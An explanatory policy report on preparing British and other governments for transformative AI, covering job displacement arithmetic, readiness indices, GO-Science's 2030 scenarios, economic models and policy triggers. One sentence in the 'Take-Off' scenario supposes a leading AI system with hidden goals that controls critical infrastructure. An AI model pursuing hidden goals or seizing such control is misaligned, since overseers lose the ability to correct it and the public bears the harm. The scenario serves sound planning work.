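# How governments can prepare civil services, workers and public finances for transformative AI

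## What governments would be preparing for

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that could do virtually all economically valuable work, or otherwise change the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. A system would meet this definition if it could keep a company's accounts, write its software, answer its customers and design its products for less than the staff cost, and could do the same for most other employers. No system on the market in December 2026 meets this definition. Some governments still plan for one because much of what they would need takes years to build, including trained officials, payment systems that work under strain and taxes that depend less on wages. The British government, for example, has drawn up scenarios for AI.

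An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. An agent handling a claim for housing support, for example, might open the file, compare the stated income with tax records, draft a decision and send it to an official for approval.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do eight of a payroll clerk's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 80 per cent, whether the employer dismisses the clerk or gives the clerk twice as many accounts. Displacement is the loss of jobs or paid work because AI does the tasks instead, as when an insurer closes a call centre of 200 people after AI agents take over the calls. A job can therefore be highly exposed without any displacement, and economists still disagree about how much displacement AI has caused so far.

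The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 billion a year and workers receive 60 billion of it, the labour share is 60 per cent. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through its staff, systems, money and legal powers. A parliament can approve an emergency payment in an afternoon, but the government can deliver it only if it has a record of who qualifies, their bank details and a computer system that can pay them all.

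### What AI can do in December 2026

In November 2026, Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Cyber security is closer to most government work than mathematics is. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had dropped below five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still.

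Attackers can use AI too. In late November a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits and state pensions and would have to support British workers if AI displaced them in large numbers. While investigations were still under way, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. He also told MPs that AI-assisted attacks in November outnumbered those of the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

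AI companies also use AI to make better AI. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the risks of this practice (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their statement that companies are "now using AI to build their next models", with evidence that this speeds up development. According to the institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, agents inside the companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If no people were needed at any point, the process would be called recursive self-improvement.

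The most detailed look at the effect comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and its tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Some acceleration at Anthropic looks likely on this evidence, but its size is much less certain. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence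 that the researchers thought most informative.

### Why speed matters more than the final level

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, careers last 40 years, and workers' ages are evenly spread. About 2,500 people then retire each year, and in normal times 2,500 young people replace them. Now suppose AI halves the number of jobs. Each row below shows the same halving over a different length of time.

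| Years in which half the jobs go | Jobs that retirement absorbs | Workers who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 45,000 |

In general, if a fraction *s* of the jobs disappears over *T* years and a career lasts *L* years, employers must dismiss a fraction *s* − *T*/*L* of the workforce, or zero if that number is negative. This estimate is crude because it assumes that employers stop hiring altogether and leaves out people who change occupation voluntarily, who would reduce the number of dismissals when jobs disappear quickly. But it shows why a ministry can leave a twenty-year decline largely to retirement and the career choices of school-leavers, but not a two-year one.

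Slow change causes problems too. In the twenty-year case, 2,500 young people a year have to find other work, which is fairly easy while other occupations are hiring but hard if most of them are shrinking at the same time. The final level of AI capability therefore still matters, because if AI ends up doing virtually all work, new entrants will eventually run out of occupations to enter. But a slow pace gives a government time to notice this and respond.

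A new tax or a rebuilt benefit system takes years to reach people after a government decides on it. Over two years, a capability that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold. These doubling times are for cyber tasks, which are only one kind of work, and they don't show how many jobs will be lost. But a law drafted for today's AI could well take effect when AI is much more capable. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, named "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments as a source of sleepless nights in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

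Fast change also forces officials to commit to policies before they know whether those policies work. If change were gradual, they could try a retraining scheme in one region, follow the participants' wages for two or three years, and fix or drop the scheme before extending it. Waiting for certainty about the pace would not solve the problem, since clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun, as de Zoete and Burnikell cautioned.

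### Two views of the pace

The main dispute is over how much time governments have. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, as a technology that can transform an economy and still be "normal".

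Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still pass clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make testing faster without losing its purpose, whereas others who notice the delay often conclude that little will change. They are equally critical of those who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to remove every such obstacle and those who would fit the technology around existing professions and procedures. They think slowing change can provide useful time, but preserving present arrangements for their own sake gets in the way of progress.

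They therefore want governments to make serious reforms to institutions while keeping them as a source of stability. They also want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing AI's risks, because they consider it the most neglected defence today. For a labour or finance ministry, this suggests steady work: changing procedures so that offices can use AI, testing programmes before expanding them, and updating taxes and benefits as evidence arrives.

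The economist Anton Korinek and others plan for a more abrupt change, in which machines could do nearly all work within years. Retraining would be much less useful if AI could learn the new occupation before the worker did. Unemployment insurance is designed to support people between jobs, so it would do little for those with no prospect of another job. Taxes on wages would raise less as labour's share of income fell. A government that takes this possibility seriously would want ways of paying people that do not depend on employment, a tax base that includes capital income, and laws drafted in advance.

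The acceleration at Anthropic partly supports this second view. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation plausibly explaining the difference. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as a sign that the company has already crossed it, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That projection depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds. *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts disagreed over how far the automation of AI research could go at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at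 Georgetown University. The AI Security Institute sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The disagreement depends partly on compounding and partly on whether success on tasks with clear answers carries over to open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between the two. In their first tests, agents wrote research papers on AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. METR's evidence does not settle the question, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. But a first round of tests is also a weak basis for predicting the next few years, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly as models improve.

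The most important uncertainty for jobs is whether organisations will be slow to use AI once it can do their work. An established bank has to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulator and persuade its staff. A new firm that runs on AI agents from its first day has fewer old practices to change, and could take the bank's customers before the bank has changed. Licensing rules and the need to win customers' trust would slow the new firm too, probably by very different amounts in banking, software and nursing. METR's study provides little evidence on this, because it measured how fast one company improves its models rather than how fast employers replace people. The evidence for rapid progress in AI research is therefore stronger at present than the evidence for rapid displacement of workers, though rapid progress could lead to rapid displacement.

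A government can start preparing before it decides which camp is right. Both camps have reason to support better measurement of AI capabilities and the labour market, and Kapoor and colleagues plan research on both subjects. Both camps also have reason to want officials who understand the technology, stronger cyber defences, and benefit systems that can take on many new claimants at short notice. These are useful in an ordinary recession or after an ordinary cyberattack, so the money is not wasted if AI advances slowly. Emergency measures should also be acceptable to both camps if parliament has debated them in advance and they start only when agreed conditions arise.

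Agreement would probably not extend to large, permanent commitments, such as an income for every citizen or an early move away from taxing wages. These are expensive if the change turns out to be gradual, but they would come very late if a government began them only after wages had fallen.

### The three jobs of preparation

One task for governments is to use AI well in their own work. Ministries have to decide where AI improves a service, test it there, protect the public from its errors, and recruit or train people who can tell when it fails. Delay also carries risks, because an office that works at its old speed may face claimants, companies and attackers who use AI agents.

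Helping people whose work disappears is a separate task, and success at the first does not guarantee success at this one. It requires governments to detect job losses early, retrain workers where there are jobs to train for, provide income support where there are none, and have an administration that can get the money to people while they still need it.

The third is to keep the public finances sound. Job displacement raises spending on support while reducing tax revenue from wages. If AI makes the economy richer, there will be money to close the gap, but more of it will be in company profits and capital gains, and many tax systems collect less from these than from wages.

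## Judging how prepared a government is

A government can be ready to use AI without being ready for what AI may do to its economy. Adopting AI takes computing power, good data, trained staff and rules for safe use. Coping with a shock, such as sudden mass job losses or a collapse in tax revenue, takes spare staff, spare money and systems that keep working under strain. A tax authority that uses AI agents to answer most of its letters is well ahead on adoption, but those agents can't replace the income tax it loses if employers dismiss a million people in a year.

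People confuse the two partly because some things help with both, such as officials who understand AI and accurate records of who earns what. But the two can also conflict. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* gives a country a higher score if individual firms can set wages flexibly, because flexible pay makes AI easier to adopt. The IMF concedes that centralised bargaining could do more to protect workers' rights and get workers retrained.

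### Four questions to ask of a plan

Anyone judging a plan should ask what the government must do, who will do it, how fast they can do it, and whether they have rehearsed it.

A useful account of what a government must do includes a quantity that people can test. Anybody can test a promise to pay 500,000 new claimants within four weeks, unlike a promise to "support displaced workers". In late 2025 Britain's employment minister, Diana Johnson, told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, though the government was planning for a range of outcomes. In *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, Vickers reports a Whitehall source as saying that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, none of them for publication. The government may therefore have had good plans, but outsiders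 could not check how large a problem they were meant to solve.

Whoever is responsible also needs the legal power to act, since a named minister without it could do little more than ask for help. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies.

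A government's speed depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a policy and the policy reaching people. Suppose a new benefit needs nine months for legislation, twelve to build the payment system and six to hire and train staff. The lead time is 27 months if these steps run in sequence, and 21 if hiring happens while the system is being built. Either is too long if most of the job losses come within a year, so anyone assessing the government should ask which steps it has already completed.

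Rehearsal is the easiest of the four to neglect. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues argue in *Governing with AI* that short political cycles reward visible modernisation over preparedness, which leaves recovery plans incomplete or untested. During the November cyberattack on Britain's benefits department, staff followed what Burnham, in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), called a "well-rehearsed plan", and regular payments continued. But practising a shutdown does not show that a department could handle three times its usual number of claims. A rehearsal is also of little use if nobody fixes the faults it exposes. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2024 that the government had not acted on many of the lessons by the time Covid-19 arrived.

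### How the two main indices work

Readiness indices turn dozens of statistics about a country into one number. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which in its 2025 edition asks how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". For that edition Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, which they grouped into six pillars:

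- *Policy capacity* covers a national vision for AI, with resources and international cooperation behind it.
- *Governance* covers principles and rules that protect people's rights.
- *AI infrastructure* covers computing power, supporting technology and data.
- *Public sector adoption* covers testing AI in government, expanding what works and delivering services online.
- *Development and diffusion* covers the AI industry, skills, and the use of AI across the economy.
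- *Resilience* covers managing the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, and preparing for new risks to safety and security.

The pillars have different weights. The published totals of eight countries, from the United States to Peru, match a weighted average to within a hundredth of a point if the weights are 25 per cent each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15 per cent each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10 per cent each for policy capacity and resilience. Half of the score therefore depends on a country's technology and AI industry, and a tenth depends on resilience, the pillar closest to readiness for shocks.

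The United States came first with 88.36 out of 100, followed by France with 80.81 and Britain with 77.75. These positions are uncertain. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the Philippines in 49th place and China in 6th, but Oxford Insights had published incorrect scores, and its corrected version of January 2026 put them 43rd and 8th. Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable, because the method changed. The 2024 edition averaged three equally weighted pillars, according to *Data Critique*, a page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, and it covered only AI in public services. China's rise from 23rd to 8th therefore reflects the new method as well as any real progress. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI.

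The IMF covers 174 economies and combines four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It first rescales every indicator *x* to run from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest:

(*x* − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the coverage of social protection schemes ranged from 5 per cent of people in the lowest country to 100 per cent in the highest, a country with 62 per cent coverage would score (62 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 0.6. The IMF then averages the indicators within each dimension, and averages the four dimensions. Because the scale is relative, a country that scores 1 did at least as well as every other country, but may still not have done well enough.

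Social protection is one of eleven indicators in a dimension that counts for a quarter of the IMF's index, so it makes up about 2.3 per cent of the total, slightly less than the number of fixed telephone lines (2.5 per cent). A country that went from the world's lowest social protection coverage to the highest would gain 0.023 points, less than the gap between Singapore (0.80) and the United States (0.77). These weights make some sense for the IMF's purpose of measuring preparedness to adopt AI, but they make the total a poor guide to how a country would cope with mass displacement of workers. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, partly because several indicators record people's perceptions. The data also describe 2023, before companies used AI agents widely.

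A third measure, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, focuses on central governments. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores survey answers about AI strategies, safeguards and use. The 2025 results leave out Germany and the United States, which did not take part.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

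Rich countries score far higher on both main indices. Iida and colleagues give North America an average of 81.51, Western Europe 64.42, and Latin America and the Caribbean 35.20. South Africa, the highest-ranked country in Sub-Saharan Africa, is 65th. India scores 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38 on the IMF's scale, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. Income does not fully explain the differences, since the World Bank finds that some poorer countries do better than their economic structure would predict.

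The IMF's *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (2024) estimates that AI could endanger 33 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 24 per cent in emerging economies and 18 per cent in low-income countries, where fewer people do highly skilled work. Poor countries may therefore face less disruption at first, but their weaker infrastructure and skills also make it harder for them to benefit. A rich country with a high adoption score may also have to prepare for a larger shock.

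### How an average hides a weak link

Suppose two benefit offices handle claims in three steps: finding the person's records, checking that the claim is genuine, and making the payment. The first office scores 90, 80 and 40 on these steps, and the second scores 70 on each, so both average 70. If each point stands for the capacity to handle 1,000 claims a week, the second office can pay 70,000 people a week, but the first can pay only 40,000 because every claim has to pass through its slow payment system.

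The average is also a poor guide to what to fix. Adding ten points to any of the uneven office's scores would raise its average to 73.3. Ten points on payments would let the office pay another 10,000 people a week, while ten points on finding records would help nobody. When the steps depend on one another, the lowest score is a better guide. An average makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when a country with few computer scientists hires them from abroad.

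The Oxford index has real cases of this kind. The table shows the scores Iida and colleagues gave two countries and the weights that fit the countries' published totals.

| Pillar | Weight | United Arab Emirates (19th) | Kenya (68th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| Governance | 15% | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 97.3 | 62.1 |
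| Development and diffusion | 25% | 57.3 | 35.5 |
| Resilience | 10% | 43.2 | 70.7 |

The United Arab Emirates ranks 49 places above Kenya, but Kenya scores much higher on resilience. With these weights, the Emirates would fall only to 28th place if its resilience score dropped to zero.

Reading the pillars separately helps, but each pillar is also an average. South Korea has the world's fifth-highest resilience score, 82.7. Régis and colleagues describe how a 2025 fire at a government data centre there disabled 647 government systems and cut people off from essential services for weeks. The pillar covers much more than backup systems, so one fire does not discredit the score. But a minister can't learn from the index whether payments would survive the loss of a data centre.

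### Whether such scores predict performance

Nobody can yet check the AI indices against a large AI shock. The closest comparison is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, shortly before Covid-19 began to spread. It scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9.

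The index did poorly in early studies. Abbey and colleagues (2020), writing in *PLOS ONE*, found that it did not predict how well the OECD's member countries responded. In *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to report a heavier burden of Covid-19, the opposite of the expected relation.

Reported deaths, however, depend on how well a country counts them. Suppose Covid-19 killed 1,000 people per million in a well-prepared country that recorded 90 per cent of the deaths, and 2,000 per million in a badly prepared one that recorded 20 per cent. The official figures would be 900 and 400, so the badly prepared country would appear to have done better despite having twice as many deaths per million. Age distorts the comparison too, because Covid-19 was much deadlier for old people and high-scoring countries tend to have more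 of them.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to correct for both problems. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), adjusted them for each country's age structure and accounted for national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. This is better evidence than the raw comparisons, though several of the researchers had worked on the index, and excess deaths in countries with poor records are estimates. A large study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) also adjusted for differences between countries, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with lower infection rates.

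The index may therefore have measured some real part of preparedness, but too little to predict how a particular country would do. The United States ranked first but had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. There is even less reason to expect the AI indices to predict how governments will handle mass job displacement, because the health index was at least designed to measure readiness for the kind of shock that came. Any future test of the AI indices will also face the counting problem, since a country with good labour statistics will record more displacement than one that barely tracks it.

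### What auditors and officials have concluded

Auditors can demand documents and question staff, so they can find weaknesses that an index would miss. In *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025), Britain's National Audit Office reported significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government computer systems. It also found that one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Iida and colleagues nonetheless gave Britain the world's third-highest resilience score a year later.

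The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 selected agencies had 282 uses for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Agency officials said they struggled to comply with federal policies and to find enough technical resources and money. Both audits are strong evidence on the topics they covered, but neither examined whether the government could support people after mass job displacement.

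The available evidence on how prepared a government is consists mostly of insiders' judgements. Liz Kendall was still Britain's technology secretary in July 2026 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026), but no longer held the post by 30 November. On that date, she argued in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and added, "This has not been the case so far". Kendall points out that no dedicated department now drives the work, and wants every department to have a named AI minister with a strategy for both the opportunities and the risks.

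As a former technology secretary, Kendall knows how much attention the cabinet gave to AI, but shares responsibility for that record and was pressing for more money before a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. Much of the post is also about adoption and industry. For example, it compares the £500 million fund for British AI start-ups with a £6 billion boost for shipbuilding. The post is good evidence about political priorities but weak evidence about whether any particular system would cope. *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), a December commentary from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, addresses disruption directly and discusses how Burnham's government could navigate the risks.

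Douglas Elmendorf directed the Congressional Budget Office, which produces the US Congress's budget forecasts, from 2009 to 2015. In July 2026 he told The Center Square, a news service, that Congress was "definitely behind" on fiscal policy for AI. He said there was no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on federal taxes and spending, even as it debated safety and national security.

Elmendorf, who left the budget office in 2015, may not know what committee staff are preparing in private, but parts of his verdict are easy to check. Congress let the main programme for workers displaced by foreign trade lapse in 2022, and had not replaced it with the broader scheme he wants, which would cover people who lose their jobs for any reason. The budget office assumes in its forecasts that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Elmendorf would assume more, though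 he stresses that nobody can know the true figure.

The United States can lead the Oxford index even if its legislature is behind in its preparations, because the index gives far more weight to computing power and a large AI industry than to plans for displaced workers. Public evidence suggests that Britain and the United States are both better prepared to adopt AI than to cope with a shock from it, but the evidence is too limited to show how large the gap is. A practical test would be more informative than another ranking. For example, a benefits department could spend a month processing three times its normal number of new claims, using invented claimants, and auditors could publish how many it would have paid on time.

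## Planning with scenarios, triggers and named owners

A benefits department has to decide how large a surge in claims to rehearse, and forecasts offer little help because experts disagree by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all jobs. Some leaders of AI companies expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years.

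Planners therefore use scenarios, each a coherent description of one possible future, to test plans rather than to predict. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack that would do great harm without first agreeing how likely it is.

### How GO-Science builds its scenarios

In June, Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of AI scenarios for every department to use. It updates a set from 2023.

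For its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science worked with more than 70 experts. It picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. For each factor it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. This gave 32 possible combinations, too many to write up, so the team checked each pair of outcomes for consistency and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

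Checking outcomes in pairs shortens the list quickly. For example, if the team decided that weak AI could not coexist with near-universal adoption, it would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can combine in eight (2³) ways. One mistaken judgement could therefore remove several futures that should have stayed on the list.

The 2026 update has six factors because GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. The scale is relative to what is plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

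| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Slow Burn*, AI progress slows after 2028 and employers give AI little autonomy. Job losses stay mostly among junior staff doing routine work, though people who have to change career often take large pay cuts. In *Open Frontier*, AI is no more capable, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, and criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks.

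In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of them. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at a pace last seen in the 2000s. In *Transformation Economy*, AI is equally capable, but from 2029 most firms automate many of their remote jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people replaced find other work. Most of the profits go abroad, wage tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises.

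*Take-Off* is the extreme scenario. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Economic growth matches the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading AI system also has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure.

GO-Science's *Open Frontier* scenario has more displacement than *Augmented Growth*, although its AI is much weaker. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they are a reason for a labour ministry to watch what employers do as well as what AI can do.

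### What the scenarios leave out

GO-Science does not assign probabilities to its five scenarios, so a plan that works in four of them could still fail in the most likely one. It also leaves out any response from the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The unemployment in the *Transformation Economy* scenario is therefore what might happen if the government did not respond.

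The set also lacks a future in which AI is very capable but employers are slow to use it. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption, and every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. It accepts that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues expect something close to the missing future, so a department that takes their view seriously would have to write a sixth scenario.

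The dates may be too late for some occupations. GO-Science quotes METR's estimate that the best AI could complete 4-minute software tasks about half the time in March 2024, and 12-hour tasks at the same rate in February 2026. Task length therefore doubled roughly every three months. In the two middle scenarios, AI can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, which is at least 160 working hours. If the recent pace held, AI would reach that level on software tasks in early 2027. If task length doubled every seven months, a slower rate that GO-Science also cites, AI would reach it in spring 2028. GO-Science warns that such figures are a poor guide to messier work or to how fast employers adopt AI. Even so, 2030 looks too late a date to plan around for software jobs.

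### Korinek and Suh's scenarios for the economy

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh use a mathematical model instead of narratives to study the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do all the work people do. In the model, machines gradually take over more of the tasks that make up the economy. This lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, but investment raises wages because people are more productive in their remaining tasks when they have more equipment. Wages rise early in automation, fall later, and collapse as the economy approaches full automation.

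After the collapse, workers earn no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If £2 of computing could do an hour of bookkeeping, no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than £2 an hour.

In the business-as-usual scenario summarised in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024), output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising. In two other scenarios, AI can do all work after 20 years or after only five, and output then grows more than tenfold while wages collapse. Over 20 years, growth of 2 per cent a year makes an economy about 50 per cent larger, while a tenfold increase requires growth of about 12 per cent a year.

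*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains that wages can fall even without full automation if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output. These results depend heavily on how complex the hardest human tasks are and how fast AI improves, and nobody knows either.

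The two sets of scenarios describe different emergencies for a finance ministry. In *Transformation Economy*, unemployed people spend less, which cancels almost all the growth Britain might have expected from AI, so the government is short of money just as more people need it. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output is plentiful but very little of it reaches people as wages, so the government has to find other ways to tax and share it. The main warning sign in Korinek and Suh's model is also different. It is falling pay, which a government could miss if it watched only the unemployment rate.

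### Stress-testing one policy

Officials stress-test a policy by asking, for each scenario, whether it would still work, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. A good example is wage insurance, which replaces part of the gap between a worker's old wage and a lower new one.

The table illustrates a hypothetical scheme that pays half the gap. Its numbers of displaced workers and its pay cuts are invented, but roughly match GO-Science's descriptions. The 50 per cent re-employment rate in the last two rows comes from GO-Science, and the other rates are invented.

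| Scenario | Displaced workers | Share who find new jobs | Average pay cut | Annual cost of the scheme | Workers it does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 100,000 | 90% | £6,000 | £0.27 billion | 10,000 |
| Open Frontier | 400,000 | 80% | £8,000 | £1.28 billion | 80,000 |
| Augmented Growth | 200,000 | 90% | £4,000 | £0.36 billion | 20,000 |
| Transformation Economy | 2,000,000 | 50% | £10,000 | £5 billion | 1,000,000 |
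| Take-Off | 3,000,000 | 50% | £10,000 | £7.5 billion | 1,500,000 |

The scheme works well in the first three scenarios, because most people who lose their jobs find lower-paid ones. In the last two, it costs far more and still gives nothing to half of the displaced workers, because they have no new wage to top up. More generous payments would not fix this, so the government would need a second measure for people without any job and would need to know which of the two to expand.

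In *Open Frontier*, the scheme is affordable, but frequent cyberattacks could stop the payments, as November's attack on the benefits department nearly did. A department that tested only the budget would miss this risk.

Departments can adapt the scenarios to their own work. Britain's health department extended *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* further into the future and examined the effects on patients, staff, and health and care services. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible. The department left out the two scenarios in which progress slows because it assumed AI would be highly capable. Leaving them out saves effort and lets the department concentrate on the more demanding cases, but the exercise can't show which plans would waste money if progress did slow.

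GO-Science recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also introduce a shock, such as the failure of a policy everyone expected to work, and see which plans depend on that policy.

### What to do now and what to hold ready

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Their first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and the tracking of AI progress. A wait-and-see approach to workforce policy belongs in the second because it assumes slow change.

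A useful test for spending today is whether a minister could defend it in the *Slow Burn* scenario. Stronger cyber defences would pass, but a permanent income for every citizen probably would not.

Officials can sort many measures more easily if they separate preparing a measure from running it. For example, drafting the law and building the payment system for an emergency income might cost £150 million, while a year of payments might cost £6 billion. The government could spend the £150 million now, as a kind of insurance, and hold back the £6 billion until people needed it. It would have to decide in advance what evidence would trigger the payments.

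### Triggers and lead times

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a policy when it is met. A usable trigger specifies the statistic, the threshold, how long the statistic must stay above it, which policy starts and what ends it. For example, an emergency payment might start when new benefit claims have been more than 30 per cent above normal for three months, and close to new applicants when claims have been back to normal for six months. Choosing the statistics is difficult.

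Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can wait for observable effects before taking economic measures. They would have security policy respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Job losses, wages and productivity can be measured as they change, so a government can match its response to the damage. Waiting also avoids spending billions on a forecast that turns out wrong.

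Sarma and colleagues recognise that the weakness of this argument is delay. Governments need years of legislative and administrative work to fund higher unemployment benefits, add places on retraining courses and set up benefits that follow workers between jobs. A government that started this work only once displacement appeared would leave workers with no protection during the worst of it.

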